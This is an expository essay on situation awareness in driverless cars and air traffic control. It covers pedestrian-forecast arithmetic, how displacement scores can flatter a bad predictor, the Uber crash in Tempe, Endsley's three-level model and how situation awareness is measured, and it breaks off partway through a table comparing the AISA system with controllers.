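A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 kilometres an hour), 30 metres from a pedestrian. She is standing 1.5 metres from its lane and may walk into it at 1.4 m/s. The brakes take effect half a second after the software decides to use them, and then slow the car at 6 m/s². To stop, the car needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

That leaves 3.75 metres, which the car covers in 0.25 seconds. If the software decides any later, the car can't stop before it reaches her. If she sets off now, she will enter the lane after 1.1 seconds and be 1.3 metres into it when the car arrives.

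The car has to rely on a forecast because it can't wait to see whether the pedestrian crosses. In a quarter of a second she would move 35 centimetres, which may be too little to distinguish from position error. The allowance for that error ranged from 19 to 96 centimetres in one set of Koschi and colleagues' recordings. Suppose the predictor gives a 90 percent chance that she stays and a 10 percent chance that she crosses.

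A planner that uses only the most likely forecast treats her as staying where she is, so the car continues at full speed. Nothing happens nine times out of ten, but on the tenth she moves, and if the software registers this after half a second and brakes fully, the car still hits her at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). A constant-velocity model leads to the same result because her velocity is zero when the forecast is made.

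With the weighted forecast, the decision depends on how bad the designers consider each outcome. If they count a collision as a thousand times worse than a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of her crossing exceeds about 0.1 percent, so at 10 percent it brakes. The car could instead order half-strength braking, 3 m/s², immediately, which would move the deadline for ordering full braking from 0.25 to about 0.53 seconds. By then she would have moved 74 centimetres, which is much easier to detect. If she hasn't moved, the car can release the brakes, having slowed by only 1.6 m/s.

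If the reachable set allows the pedestrian to start walking at 1.4 m/s at any moment, it includes the lane from 1.1 seconds onwards. The car then has to brake within a quarter of a second, however unlikely she is to cross, and would have to do the same for everyone standing that close to the road. To pass such people without braking, a car must always be able either to stop before reaching them or to get its front past them before they could reach the lane. With these figures, that limits its speed to about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h).

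Reachable sets are often criticised for being too cautious. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of a zebra crossing where an oversized set for one pedestrian holds up two approaching vehicles. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a compromise that uses most-likely forecasts to model how traffic interacts and reachable sets to check that the chosen manoeuvre is safe.

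The guarantee holds only if pedestrians stay within the assumed limits. Under Koschi and colleagues' default acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s², a standing pedestrian can move at most 1.2 metres in two seconds. Without allowances for her body and for measurement error, the predicted set would stop short of the lane. Yet someone who goes from standing to 1.4 m/s within a second has accelerated at more than twice that limit. The sets contained every recorded movement of 11 pedestrians observed from a moving car and 389 on a street in Zurich. But these people were walking, not running, and generous allowances for measurement error made their movements easier to contain.

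Adding the traffic rules changes the result again. Away from a crossing, the software excludes the road from her predicted positions for as long as she could still obey the rules, so the car drives on as it would with the most-likely forecast. Once she steps out, the software drops the rule, but by then the quarter-second has probably passed. Koschi and colleagues suggest switching the rules off in advance for, say, a child playing beside the road. That would help, but only if the car has already comprehended that the child is playing.

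### How a bad forecast gets a good score

Researchers usually score a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what road users did in a recording. If *p̂ₜ* is the predicted position at step *t*, *pₜ* the actual one and *T* the last step, then

average displacement error = (1/*T*) Σ |*p̂ₜ* − *pₜ*|,

final displacement error = |*p̂_T* − *p_T*|.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the real endpoint. *LANet* (2025) uses the common threshold of 2.0 metres.

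Suppose 10 of 100 pedestrians like the one above cross, and a predictor forecasts that all 100 stay. Over two seconds, its error is zero for the 90 who stay. For the 10 who cross, the error averages 1.4 metres and ends at 2.8 metres. Across all 100, the average displacement error is 14 centimetres, the final error is 28 centimetres and the miss rate is 10 percent. These scores look good, although the predictor missed every crossing. If the test covers only 1.4 seconds, the miss rate falls to zero because an error of 1.96 metres is within the threshold, even though each of the 10 is by then 46 centimetres into the lane.

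Most benchmarks let a predictor submit several paths and score only the one closest to the truth. This is fair to a predictor that allows for different outcomes, but *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) points out that on the road nobody can know in advance which path will be closest. The paper therefore averages the error over 20 forecasts.

Best-of-several scoring also ignores the probabilities assigned to each path. A predictor that gives crossing a 1 percent chance, when the true figure is 10 percent, scores perfectly as long as "stay" and "cross" are both on its list. One widely used variant adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final error in metres, where *p* is the probability given to the best path. Over the 100 pedestrians, the average penalty is 0.098 for the predictor that assigns 1 percent and 0.090 for one that correctly assigns 10 percent. The difference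 is equivalent to less than a centimetre of error, although the crossing probability a car would use to decide whether to brake differs tenfold.

A more informative test is to connect the predictor to a planner and see how the car drives. Bouzidi and colleagues did this in 50 simulated scenes, built from real recordings, in which the car had to interact closely with another road user. They compared a planner that used only the most likely path for each road user with a contingency planner, which kept plans ready for several possible paths. The table shows their collision rates converted into numbers of scenes.

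| Source of the forecasts | Collisions, most likely path only | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recording | 6 | 1 |
| MTR, a large neural network | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86 percent fewer parameters | 8 | 1 |
| Wayformer, another neural network | 7 | 3 |
| Simple formulas for motion | 9 | 2 |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the contingency planner's advantage largely to its use of several futures, but that can't be the whole explanation. With perfect knowledge there is only one future to plan for, and switching to the contingency planner still reduced collisions from six to one. It also drove somewhat more slowly. The small network beat the large one by only three scenes, which is too few to show that it was better. A safer conclusion is that a few centimetres of accuracy didn't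 visibly improve safety. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) likewise found no significant correlation between average displacement error on a fixed dataset and driving performance.

### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

Other people react to the car, so what they do next depends partly on what it does. Suppose a car has to merge into dense motorway traffic. If its software forecasts the other vehicles without considering its own plan, it predicts that the driver behind the gap will keep her speed and the gap will stay too small, so the car waits, possibly for a long time. If the software forecasts what she will do once the car starts to move over, it will probably predict that she will brake, and so the car merges. Ullrich and colleagues describe a general pattern in which forecasts conditioned on the car's plan lead to more aggressive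 driving and unconditioned forecasts lead to more reactive driving.

The same goes for the pedestrian at the kerb. Few people walk out in front of a car that is clearly not slowing down, so a forecast that assumes the car will drive on would probably put the chance of her crossing below 10 percent. A forecast that assumes it will brake would put the chance higher. The car can help make either forecast come true by acting on it. Driving on is dangerous if she hasn't seen the car, because then she isn't reacting to it.

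Conditioned forecasts are also hard to test, because a recording includes only how people responded to what the recording car did, not how they would have responded to something else. Bouzidi and colleagues' simulation has the same limitation. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, even where a real driver would have made room for it.

Ullrich and colleagues report growing efforts to let prediction and planning inform each other, instead of the traditional approach of predicting first and then planning. The aim is a car that drives neither too aggressively nor so cautiously that it gets stuck. With this approach, the planner has to propose an action before the predictor can forecast its results, so projection is no longer finished when the decision begins.

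### Rare and unfamiliar situations

Learned predictors get worse when traffic differs from their training data, but how much worse depends on the kind of difference. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, MTR's average error (best of six paths) rose only slightly, from 0.60 metres on data like its training data to 0.64 on a dataset it had not trained on. The error was much larger, 0.94 metres, in the 50 interactive scenes. Forecasts matter most in situations like these, where road users have to deal with one another.

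*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tested unfamiliarity more systematically, using about 500,000 trajectories recorded by Waymo. It grouped these by the road user's own circumstances, such as speed and lane, and by its social circumstances, such as who was nearby and how fast they were closing in, and kept some difficult groups out of training. When both sets of circumstances were familiar but their combination was new, the final error of a small version of MTR rose by 7.8 percent. When at least one set was entirely new, the error rose by 19.0 percent, from 4.33 to 5.15 metres. Both test sets were about 20 percent harder than the familiar data by a separate measure, so the gap between the two results probably reflects unfamiliarity and not just difficulty. *LongComp*'s changes to the network reduced the 19.0 percent increase only to 15.6 percent.

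*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examined whether predictors rely on irrelevant road users. It used about 45,000 Waymo scenes in which human annotators had marked who influenced the recording car's behaviour. The researchers trained the predictors on scenes with relatively few irrelevant road users, then tested them on the scenes with the most, before and after deleting those road users. The deletions raised the final error by 21 percent on average and the miss rate by 26 percent, though ideally they would have changed nothing. When scenes were split randomly between training and testing, the increases were about 1 percent.

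Not all of that is due to the deletions. The average includes a naive baseline that receives neither the map nor any information about other road users, so deleting road users can't have affected it. Its final error still rose by 12 percent, which suggests that the test scenes were already harder before the deletions. The four proper predictors got worse by 21 to 27 percent, so perhaps half of their decline has a cause other than the missing road users.

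Both studies rearrange ordinary recordings, which contain few or no real emergencies, so they probably understate the problem. There is also no agreed definition of a rare case. *SAIL* (2026) argues that selecting cases only by how rare they are, or only by how badly predictors do on them, misses some critical cases.

Although people often drive at night, standard collections of pedestrian footage contain few night-time clips. Takken and You (2026) report that one has none and another has 3 out of 347. For *NightSteps*, they assembled night-time dashcam footage from six cities and compared forecasts of whether pedestrians would cross. People were right 88 percent of the time, ChatGPT 79 percent and Gemini 60 percent. The comparison didn't include specialised predictors, which reach about 90 percent in daylight, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose after dark. Takken and You also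 kept only footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible, which leaves out the people a car is most likely to notice too late.

A network's internal representation of a hazard can also form too late. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained a simple classifier to read the positions of surrounding vehicles from the internal activity of learned driving models. In one model, the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit became clear only in the last ten time steps before the collision, too late to avoid it. Such a delay would barely change an error score averaged over a whole drive.

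## Whether the three levels form a hierarchy

People who call the three levels hierarchical may mean any of four things, and Endsley rejects at least one of them. Perception, comprehension and projection seem to happen in order, because software has to locate a pedestrian before it can predict where she will go. If they do, engineers can test a system from the bottom up, and an investigator who finds a perception error can stop looking for the cause.

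| Claim | What it would mean for the controller with two airliners | Endsley's position |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: each level requires the one below | Without the altitudes she cannot recognise the conflict | Accepts a loose version: the higher levels build on the lower, which may be incomplete |
| Order: each level begins when the one below is finished | She reads every track, then works out what they mean, then forecasts | Denies it |
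| Value: a higher level is better awareness | Foreseeing the conflict is better than having read the altitudes | Asserts it |
| Layering: the stored picture itself has layers | Her picture has tracks at the bottom and conflicts on top | Leaves it open |

The claim about value holds for people because someone who foresees a conflict has usually noticed and understood the aircraft too. It holds less well for machines, since a conflict alert that merely extrapolates two tracks has projection but almost no comprehension. Arranging a system in layers is a design choice and doesn't determine the order of processing. In an S-Graph, for example, the room layer helps correct the wall layer below it.

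### The dispute over linearity

Stanton and colleagues find a "linear or sequential flavour" in definitions of SA, though they admit that the point is contentious. They object that skilled people often act with very little fresh input. A driver on a familiar road relies largely on what she expects, and her expectations sometimes override what is there. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of research in several fields, reports a similar criticism that the three levels oversimplify processes that are intertwined and keep adapting. Adams and Pew describe this intertwining among airline crews in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*. What a pilot already expects and understands affects how easily he becomes aware of something, and that new awareness then changes his understanding.

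Endsley considers this charge a misunderstanding of her model. In her view, the levels rank how good a person's awareness is and are not stages of processing. A controller who suspects a conflict looks for the altitudes that would confirm it, so comprehension directs perception. The controller can also fill a gap with a default value, for instance by assuming that an airliner is still climbing, as airliners usually are at that point, and so foresee a conflict without checking.

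Endsley seems to be right that her model is iterative. *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness*, which applies the model to intelligence work, also describes it this way, with comprehension driving the search for new data. But the critics are right about how people often use it. IEEE's guide *Situational Awareness* states that each level depends on those below it, so a misperceived sensor reading leads to incorrect comprehension and then a flawed projection. The hospital study made a similar assumption when it recorded only the lowest-level error in each chain. Although Endsley's model includes feedback, it doesn't specify when the feedback operates or how strong it is, which an engineer would need to know.

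### The Uber crash in Tempe

Necessity is easier to test on a machine than on a person, because engineers can often read what each part of the machine computed. The best-documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to a reconstruction by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

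| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change; along the left lane when the classification lasts |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
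| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its category. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane were generally given the goal of following that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

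Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. A single position doesn't show a direction, so each change discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When a classification lasted, the software began to build a new history, but at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact that history covered only a few tenths of a second. At walking pace she would have moved half a metre or less in that time, and the software predicted that she would follow the lane.

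The forecast made 1.5 seconds before impact was especially harmful. The software expected the pedestrian to stay still, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed speed, and only while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers, but it had not built that expectation into the software.

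### Predicting the collision without a classification

The software didn't need to know what the object was to predict a collision, so the crash is not good evidence for necessity, even though projection failed after perception went wrong. The NTSB's measurements imply that the woman walked roughly nine metres in the last 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. When the car was 74 metres away, 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have taken 3.7 seconds to reach her path at its current speed. At the same pace, she would have walked another 5.9 metres in that time, to within half a metre of where the car hit her. A constant-velocity forecast, which doesn't require classifying the object, would have put her in front of the car.

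That forecast would also have come early enough for the car to stop. The software could normally brake at up to 7 m/s², but it took 1.4 seconds to reach that level because it limited how abruptly braking could increase. Stopping from 20 m/s within these limits takes about 42 metres. The car still had nearly 50 metres in which to stop when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

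In the last forecast in the table, the software correctly predicted a conflict, even though both the category and the predicted movement were probably wrong. It still classified her as a bicycle and had presumably assigned that bicycle the goal of riding along the car's lane, whereas she was walking across it.

Whether a piece of information is necessary therefore has to be judged case by case. Position and movement were essential here, but the category was not. The category would matter more for a woman standing at the kerb, because she has no movement to extrapolate and, unlike a post in the same place, she might cross.

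The usual method of counting errors by level would miss this. A coder who recorded only the lowest-level fault would probably classify the Tempe crash as a perception error, and an engineer reading the count would try to improve the classifier. Uber also changed how the software made predictions. It now keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and it treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself. The new software also differed in several ways, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

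The failures went beyond the software. In its statement of probable cause, reproduced in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026), the agency blames the human operator for failing to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show. The agency also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggest it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

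### When expectation comes first

The claim about order is harder to defend than the claim about necessity. In almost every driverless car, tracking software predicts where each object will appear before matching the next detection to that object, so a simple form of projection precedes part of perception.

Some designers also use comprehension to decide where a car should look, because processing all the sensor data in real time takes a lot of computing power. Ullrich and colleagues report that early methods perceived the whole scene and then filtered the results with simple rules, such as keeping the nearest objects. Newer methods analyse the situation first and use the analysis to direct perception. On a street outside a school, for example, a car might examine the gaps between parked vehicles more closely than the upper floors of the buildings.

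Expectations can mislead a machine much as they mislead a driver on a familiar road. In Tempe, the system's forecast relied on the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes, and did not use the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. The spacecraft DART had a similar fault, because its software gave too much weight to its own estimates. Endsley's point that the levels do not run in a fixed order therefore applies to machines too, though their designers have to decide how far an expectation may override a measurement.

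### What the success rates add up to

Where projection does depend on the lower levels, small error rates accumulate. Suppose that a car's perception is right in 99 percent of situations. When perception is right, comprehension is right in 98 percent of cases, and when both are right, projection is right in 95 percent. The chance that all three are right is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.922,

or 92.2 percent. Out of 10,000 situations, perception is right in 9,900, perception and comprehension in 9,702, and all three in about 9,217. The multiplication doesn't assume that errors at different levels are independent, because each rate covers only the cases in which the levels below succeeded. Testing a module with correct inputs gives a rate of roughly this kind.

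The result differs from the success rate of projection because a forecast can be right despite an error at a lower level. In this example, perception or comprehension is wrong in 298 situations. If the forecast is still right in 60 percent of them, projection succeeds in about 94.0 percent of all situations.

It is also not the rate of safe action. Let *s* be the chance that the car acts safely when all three levels are right, and *u* the chance that it does so when at least one is wrong. Then

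P(safe) = 0.922*s* + 0.078*u*.

Two cars with the same record of awareness can differ in how often they are safe. A car that slows down for anything it can't identify might have *s* = 0.999 and *u* = 0.97, which makes it safe in 99.7 percent of situations. A car that keeps its speed when it can't identify something might have the same *s* but a *u* of only 0.50, which makes it safe in 96.0 percent.

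Correct awareness doesn't guarantee safe action either, so *s* can be well below 1. Uber's software forecast the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for the first second after such a forecast. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and in such cases the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning. Harder braking would still have reduced the speed of the impact.

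The figure also depends on what counts as a situation. A car processes many sensor readings every second, and an error that the next reading corrects may do no harm. The Tempe software kept making related errors for more than four seconds. Counting each reading separately would give those errors the same weight in the percentage as an equal number of isolated errors spread over a month of driving.

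### Modular, end-to-end and intermediate designs

The calculation is easiest to apply to a modular system, where engineers can inspect what each component passes to the next. Perception produces a list of objects or a map of free space, prediction adds likely paths, and planning chooses the car's own path. Even in such a system, the components match Endsley's levels only loosely. Ullrich and colleagues point out that SA runs through several modules and is not a separate one. Comprehension is closely tied to perception, and projection extends into planning, because a planner has to estimate the chance of a collision to choose a path.

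The practical advantage of modules is their fixed interfaces. A developer can check each module against its own specification and replace one without rechecking the whole system, as long as the new module also meets its specification.

In an end-to-end system, nobody specifies that the network must first represent a pedestrian and then forecast her path. The network may still do something equivalent, and researchers have recovered the positions of nearby vehicles from the internal activity of learned driving models. But researchers then have to look for the three levels inside the network, and the levels may not be separate or occur in a fixed order.

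In intermediate designs, developers train the whole chain together but keep distinct parts for detection, forecasting and planning. These parts can pass each other learned numerical codes as well as labelled objects, and extra outputs translate the codes into boxes and paths that people can read. The translation is useful, but if the planner works from the codes, a displayed box around a pedestrian doesn't prove that the planner took the pedestrian into account.

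The Tempe crash offers some support for the less modular designs. Uber's software had to put each object into one of four categories, and a hand-written rule discarded the object's history whenever its category changed. An end-to-end network needs no such categories and could learn to use movement directly, but it could also learn to ignore people who cross in unusual places if its training recordings contained few of them.

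### When the levels depend on each other

Ullrich and colleagues argue that the levels in automated driving increasingly depend on one another in both directions. Analysing the situation improves perception, and forecasting improves the car's understanding of the situation. Forecasts conditioned on the car's own plan extend this loop to the decision. They think this limits how well a system can be checked module by module. Every value passed between modules may be permissible, yet the modules' conclusions may depend on one another in a circle.

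Suppose the situation analysis classifies the left side of a street as unimportant. Perception then uses less computing power there and misses a cyclist. Because perception reports nothing on the left, the analysis keeps classifying that side as unimportant. Both modules have met their specifications, and testing either one alone would find no fault.

This argument is sound, but Ullrich and his co-authors don't measure how often such circles cause failures. The Tempe crash shows that valid values can combine badly even without a circle. "Vehicle", "other" and "stationary" were all valid outputs, and the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

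Uber's software arguably had too little feedback, so removing it would be a poor remedy. An object that moves steadily sideways across several lanes at walking pace is probably not a car. A classifier that used this movement might have settled on "pedestrian" while Uber's car could still stop.

Switching to an end-to-end system doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the interfaces between modules, so the modules can no longer be checked separately. Ullrich and colleagues say briefly that the lack of modular validation and of interpretable layers makes concerns about safety and explainability worse. The NTSB could compile the Tempe timeline because the software had recorded a category and a predicted path at each moment, and the timeline shows where the history disappeared. A plain end-to-end network might have left only the sensor recordings and the driving commands, and investigators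 would have had to find out by experiment what the network had detected.

Two-way dependence therefore weakens the assurance that sound modules will form a sound system, but it leaves the intermediate results readable. An end-to-end design loses most of that assurance and most of that readability. On this evidence, modules with feedback seem the better choice where investigators may have to explain a crash, provided that developers also test the modules together. For example, developers could replay a recorded drive with the feedback disconnected and check whether the cyclist on the left reappears.

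## Measuring awareness in people and in machines

After the Tempe crash, investigators could read what Uber's software had computed at each moment. Human-factors researchers cannot observe an air traffic controller's thoughts this directly, so they have developed indirect methods of measuring SA. Engineers trying to score a machine's awareness have mostly started from these methods, though not all of them suit machines.

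### Questioning the operator

The best-known method is Endsley's SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. It works as follows:

1. The researcher analyses the goals of the job, as Endsley and Rodgers did for controllers, and turns the resulting list of information needs into questions at all three levels.
2. The operator practises in a few training trials and then begins a simulated task.
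3. At a random moment, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the displays. The first freeze comes at least three minutes into the task, and later ones follow at intervals of three to six minutes.
4. The operator answers about 10 to 15 questions in two minutes or less, and the simulation resumes.
5. The researcher compares the answers with the ground truth and scores each question or each level separately.

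Suppose the simulation freezes when the two airliners from the first example are 80 and 84 miles from their crossing point. A Level 1 question might ask the controller to mark every aircraft on an empty map. A Level 3 question might ask which pairs will lose separation within ten minutes if nobody intervenes. The simulator can calculate that these two will lose separation in 9.9 minutes, so a controller who answers "none" is wrong at Level 3 even if she marked every position correctly. Averaging all the questions would hide this error, which is why Endsley wants the levels scored separately.

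Sarter and Woods objected in 1995 that freezing the simulation to question operators may disturb the awareness it is meant to measure, since an operator who is asked about altitude learns that altitude matters. Because the displays are blank during the questions, the test also partly measures memory, so pilots who read their approach speeds from pointers on the dial would do badly on it.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the displays visible and lets the task continue while the operator is questioned. A signal tells her that a question is waiting, she accepts it when she has time, and the researcher measures how long she takes to answer correctly. Someone who knows where to find a fact should answer quickly even without having memorised it, so SPAM suits the speed pointers much better than blanking the displays does. However, operators who can postpone a question tend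 to answer it in a quiet moment, so the researcher learns less about busy periods.

In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate themselves, usually after the task. They rate their understanding of the situation (*U*), the demand on their attention (*D*) and the attention they could supply (*S*). The usual formula is

SA = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

A controller might rate her understanding at 15 and her supply of attention at 20 in both a quiet session and a busy one, but rate the demand at 9 in the quiet session and 18 in the busy one. Her SART score would fall from 26 to 17, even though she reported understanding both equally well. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports the frequent criticism that SART largely measures mental workload. SART also misses some gaps in awareness, because a controller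 who never noticed an aircraft has no reason to lower her rating.

Researchers can also infer awareness from performance without questioning the operator, but an operator can perform well with poor SA. Green and colleagues, who advise on military tests, cite an experiment by Endsley in which people monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than people who had partial automation or none. Performance looks fine while such automation works, so the poor understanding shows only when the operator has to take over.

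### How well these measures work

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM. In studies where researchers had reason to expect a difference in SA, for example between two displays, she counted how often each measure detected it. SAGAT did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies and SPAM in 64 percent. SPAM also harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that used it, whereas none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any. She found no support for the suspicion that SAGAT scores depend on working memory.

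SAGAT's success rate rose to 94 percent in 64 studies that followed its procedure properly and had enough participants. This figure shouldn't be compared with SPAM's 64 percent, because larger samples make any measure more likely to detect a difference.

Detecting an expected difference doesn't prove that a measure captures SA, either. A busier display may well reduce awareness, but it also raises workload, so a questionnaire that measures only workload would detect a difference too. Some measures may also have failed to detect a difference because the researchers expected one that did not exist.

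Endsley's separate 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, compared self-ratings with these question-based measures. Some studies found a moderate correlation, but most found no significant one. Endsley's explanation, which seems right, is that self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness. That confidence is worth knowing about because an operator who wrongly believes she has the full picture won't look for what is missing.

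The evidence that SA scores predict performance is weaker than Endsley's review suggests. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. She justified this by arguing that not every aspect of SA is relevant to every measure of performance. But she judged relevance by whether the correlation was significant, which guarantees a favourable result. In a study of 24 people, the typical size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to meet even the looser threshold, so the average excluded any smaller correlation from a study of that size.

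Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers and included all 241 correlations. The mean correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so SA accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in performance rather than 21 percent.

Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, a single test has a 41 percent chance of being significant. A typical paper reported three, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

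1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79.

The score therefore depends heavily on how many correlations a paper happens to report.

A wider search gave a similar result. In *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) combined 492 correlations between SA and performance and obtained a mean of 0.24, with individual effects plausibly ranging from −0.20 to 0.60. They conclude that theories that treat SA as fundamental to performance may need revision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

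A modest correlation between SA scores and performance is compatible with Endsley's model, in which a well-informed operator can still decide badly. But it means that a better SA score is no substitute for evidence of better performance, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better one when the operator is a machine.

### Reading a machine's memory

Engineers can record a machine's variables at every time step and compare them with the ground truth afterwards, without freezing anything or asking questions that might give hints. The counterpart of SPAM's response time is the delay between an event and the moment the correct value appears in the record. Many systems also attach a probability to each estimate, which is the counterpart of a self-rating. If a car assigns a 90 percent probability to each of 1,000 detected objects, about 900 of them should exist.

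The main difficulty is that the recorded variable may not be the one that controls the machine's actions. For example, a drone might have two estimates of its distance to a mast, one from its camera that appears on the operator's screen and one from its radar that controls its steering. If the radar estimate is wrong, a tester who reads only the camera estimate could give the drone a perfect score for awareness when it is about to hit the mast.

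A tester can check whether a variable guides a drone's steering by replaying the flight, changing the variable and seeing whether the drone steers differently. Smirnova and colleagues did something similar when they removed the identity of traffic signs and found that their planner's compliance with the signs fell sharply. In people, too, a pilot's answer during a simulation freeze may not reflect what guided his actions, but researchers cannot alter a single one of his beliefs to find out, so machines are easier to study in this respect.

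SAGAT questions come from an analysis of the job, but a machine's developers will be tempted to test only the variables the machine already has. Such a test can't reveal variables the developers forgot. For example, Endsley and Rodgers found that air traffic controllers need to know how far to trust their data. Software with no variable for trust could still score 100 percent if the test had no questions about trust. A better test would take its questions from an independent analysis of the job and count a missing variable as a wrong answer.

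Some questions that help measure a person's awareness are nearly useless for measuring a machine's. An air traffic controller has limited attention, so it is useful to ask whether she knows a particular aircraft's altitude. A program connected to a simulator receives every altitude automatically, and if the tester takes the ground truth from the same simulator, a correct answer shows little more than that the data arrived intact.

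For military tests, Green and colleagues suggest scoring the reports that soldiers make anyway about the enemy and their surroundings. If a sensor operator's orders cover 50 items and the testers know the truth about all of them, they can count how many he reported, how many he got right and how long he took. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method. The method would transfer to machines fairly easily because most monitoring systems also produce reports, so the same score could apply to people and machines.

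### AISA and the air traffic controllers

The EU-funded AISA project made one of the few direct comparisons between human and machine situation awareness. Its system monitors aircraft flying between airports. A knowledge graph stores each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and current instructions, along with facts about the airspace, and a reasoning engine applies rules based on controllers' expertise.

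One rule checks whether an aircraft will reach its required exit altitude before it leaves the sector, the block of airspace that a controller is responsible for. If the aircraft has 2,000 feet to climb and is 40 miles from the exit, flying at eight miles a minute, it has five minutes and must climb at least 400 feet a minute. Another rule produces a message when an aircraft is less than two minutes from the boundary and the controller should hand it over to the next sector. To forecast conflicts, the system uses a machine-learning module instead of rules. The module is trained on historical data and predicts how close each pair of aircraft will come and when.

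*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) tested the system against 20 licensed controllers in a simulator at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company. The main exercises lasted 5 to 23 minutes and involved 19 to 32 aircraft. People playing the pilots deliberately disobeyed some instructions, such as by flying past an assigned altitude or not descending when first told to. In one scenario, military areas opened and closed during the exercise.

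The researchers selected 20 of the 80 main exercises at random. They defined five indicators of SA and counted how many times each side maintained it.

| Indicator | Occasions | Controllers kept SA | System kept SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting when an aircraft deviates from instructions | 458 | 440 (96.1%) | 458 (100%) |
| Handing aircraft over on time | 307 | 303 (98.7%) | 307 (100%) |
| Accepting an aircraft on the screen after its first call | 533 | 529 (99.2%) | 533 (100%) |
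| Keeping aircraft out of restricted airspace | 120 | 119 (99.2%) | 120 (100%) |
| Detecting conflicts | 78 | 62 (79.5%) | 68 (87.2%) |

Samardžić and colleagues conclude that the system's SA is adequate and comparable with controllers' SA, and that the system can make up for lapses in theirs. However, the two columns of figures measure different things.

### Two different tests

Controllers had to act in time, whereas the system mostly had to produce a message.

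| Indicator | Controller failed if | System failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations | No correction came within 30 seconds | No message about the deviation appeared |
| Handover | The aircraft crossed the boundary without a handover, or without an instruction to fly at its exit altitude | No message appeared two minutes before the boundary, or none warned that the aircraft would miss its exit altitude |
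| First call | The controller had not accepted the aircraft after 30 seconds | No message about the call appeared |
| Restricted airspace | An aircraft entered an active area | No message appeared about a route through the area, or about a route that had become available |
| Conflicts | The simulator's alert went off, two minutes before a loss of separation | The predicted minimum distance exceeded the actual one |

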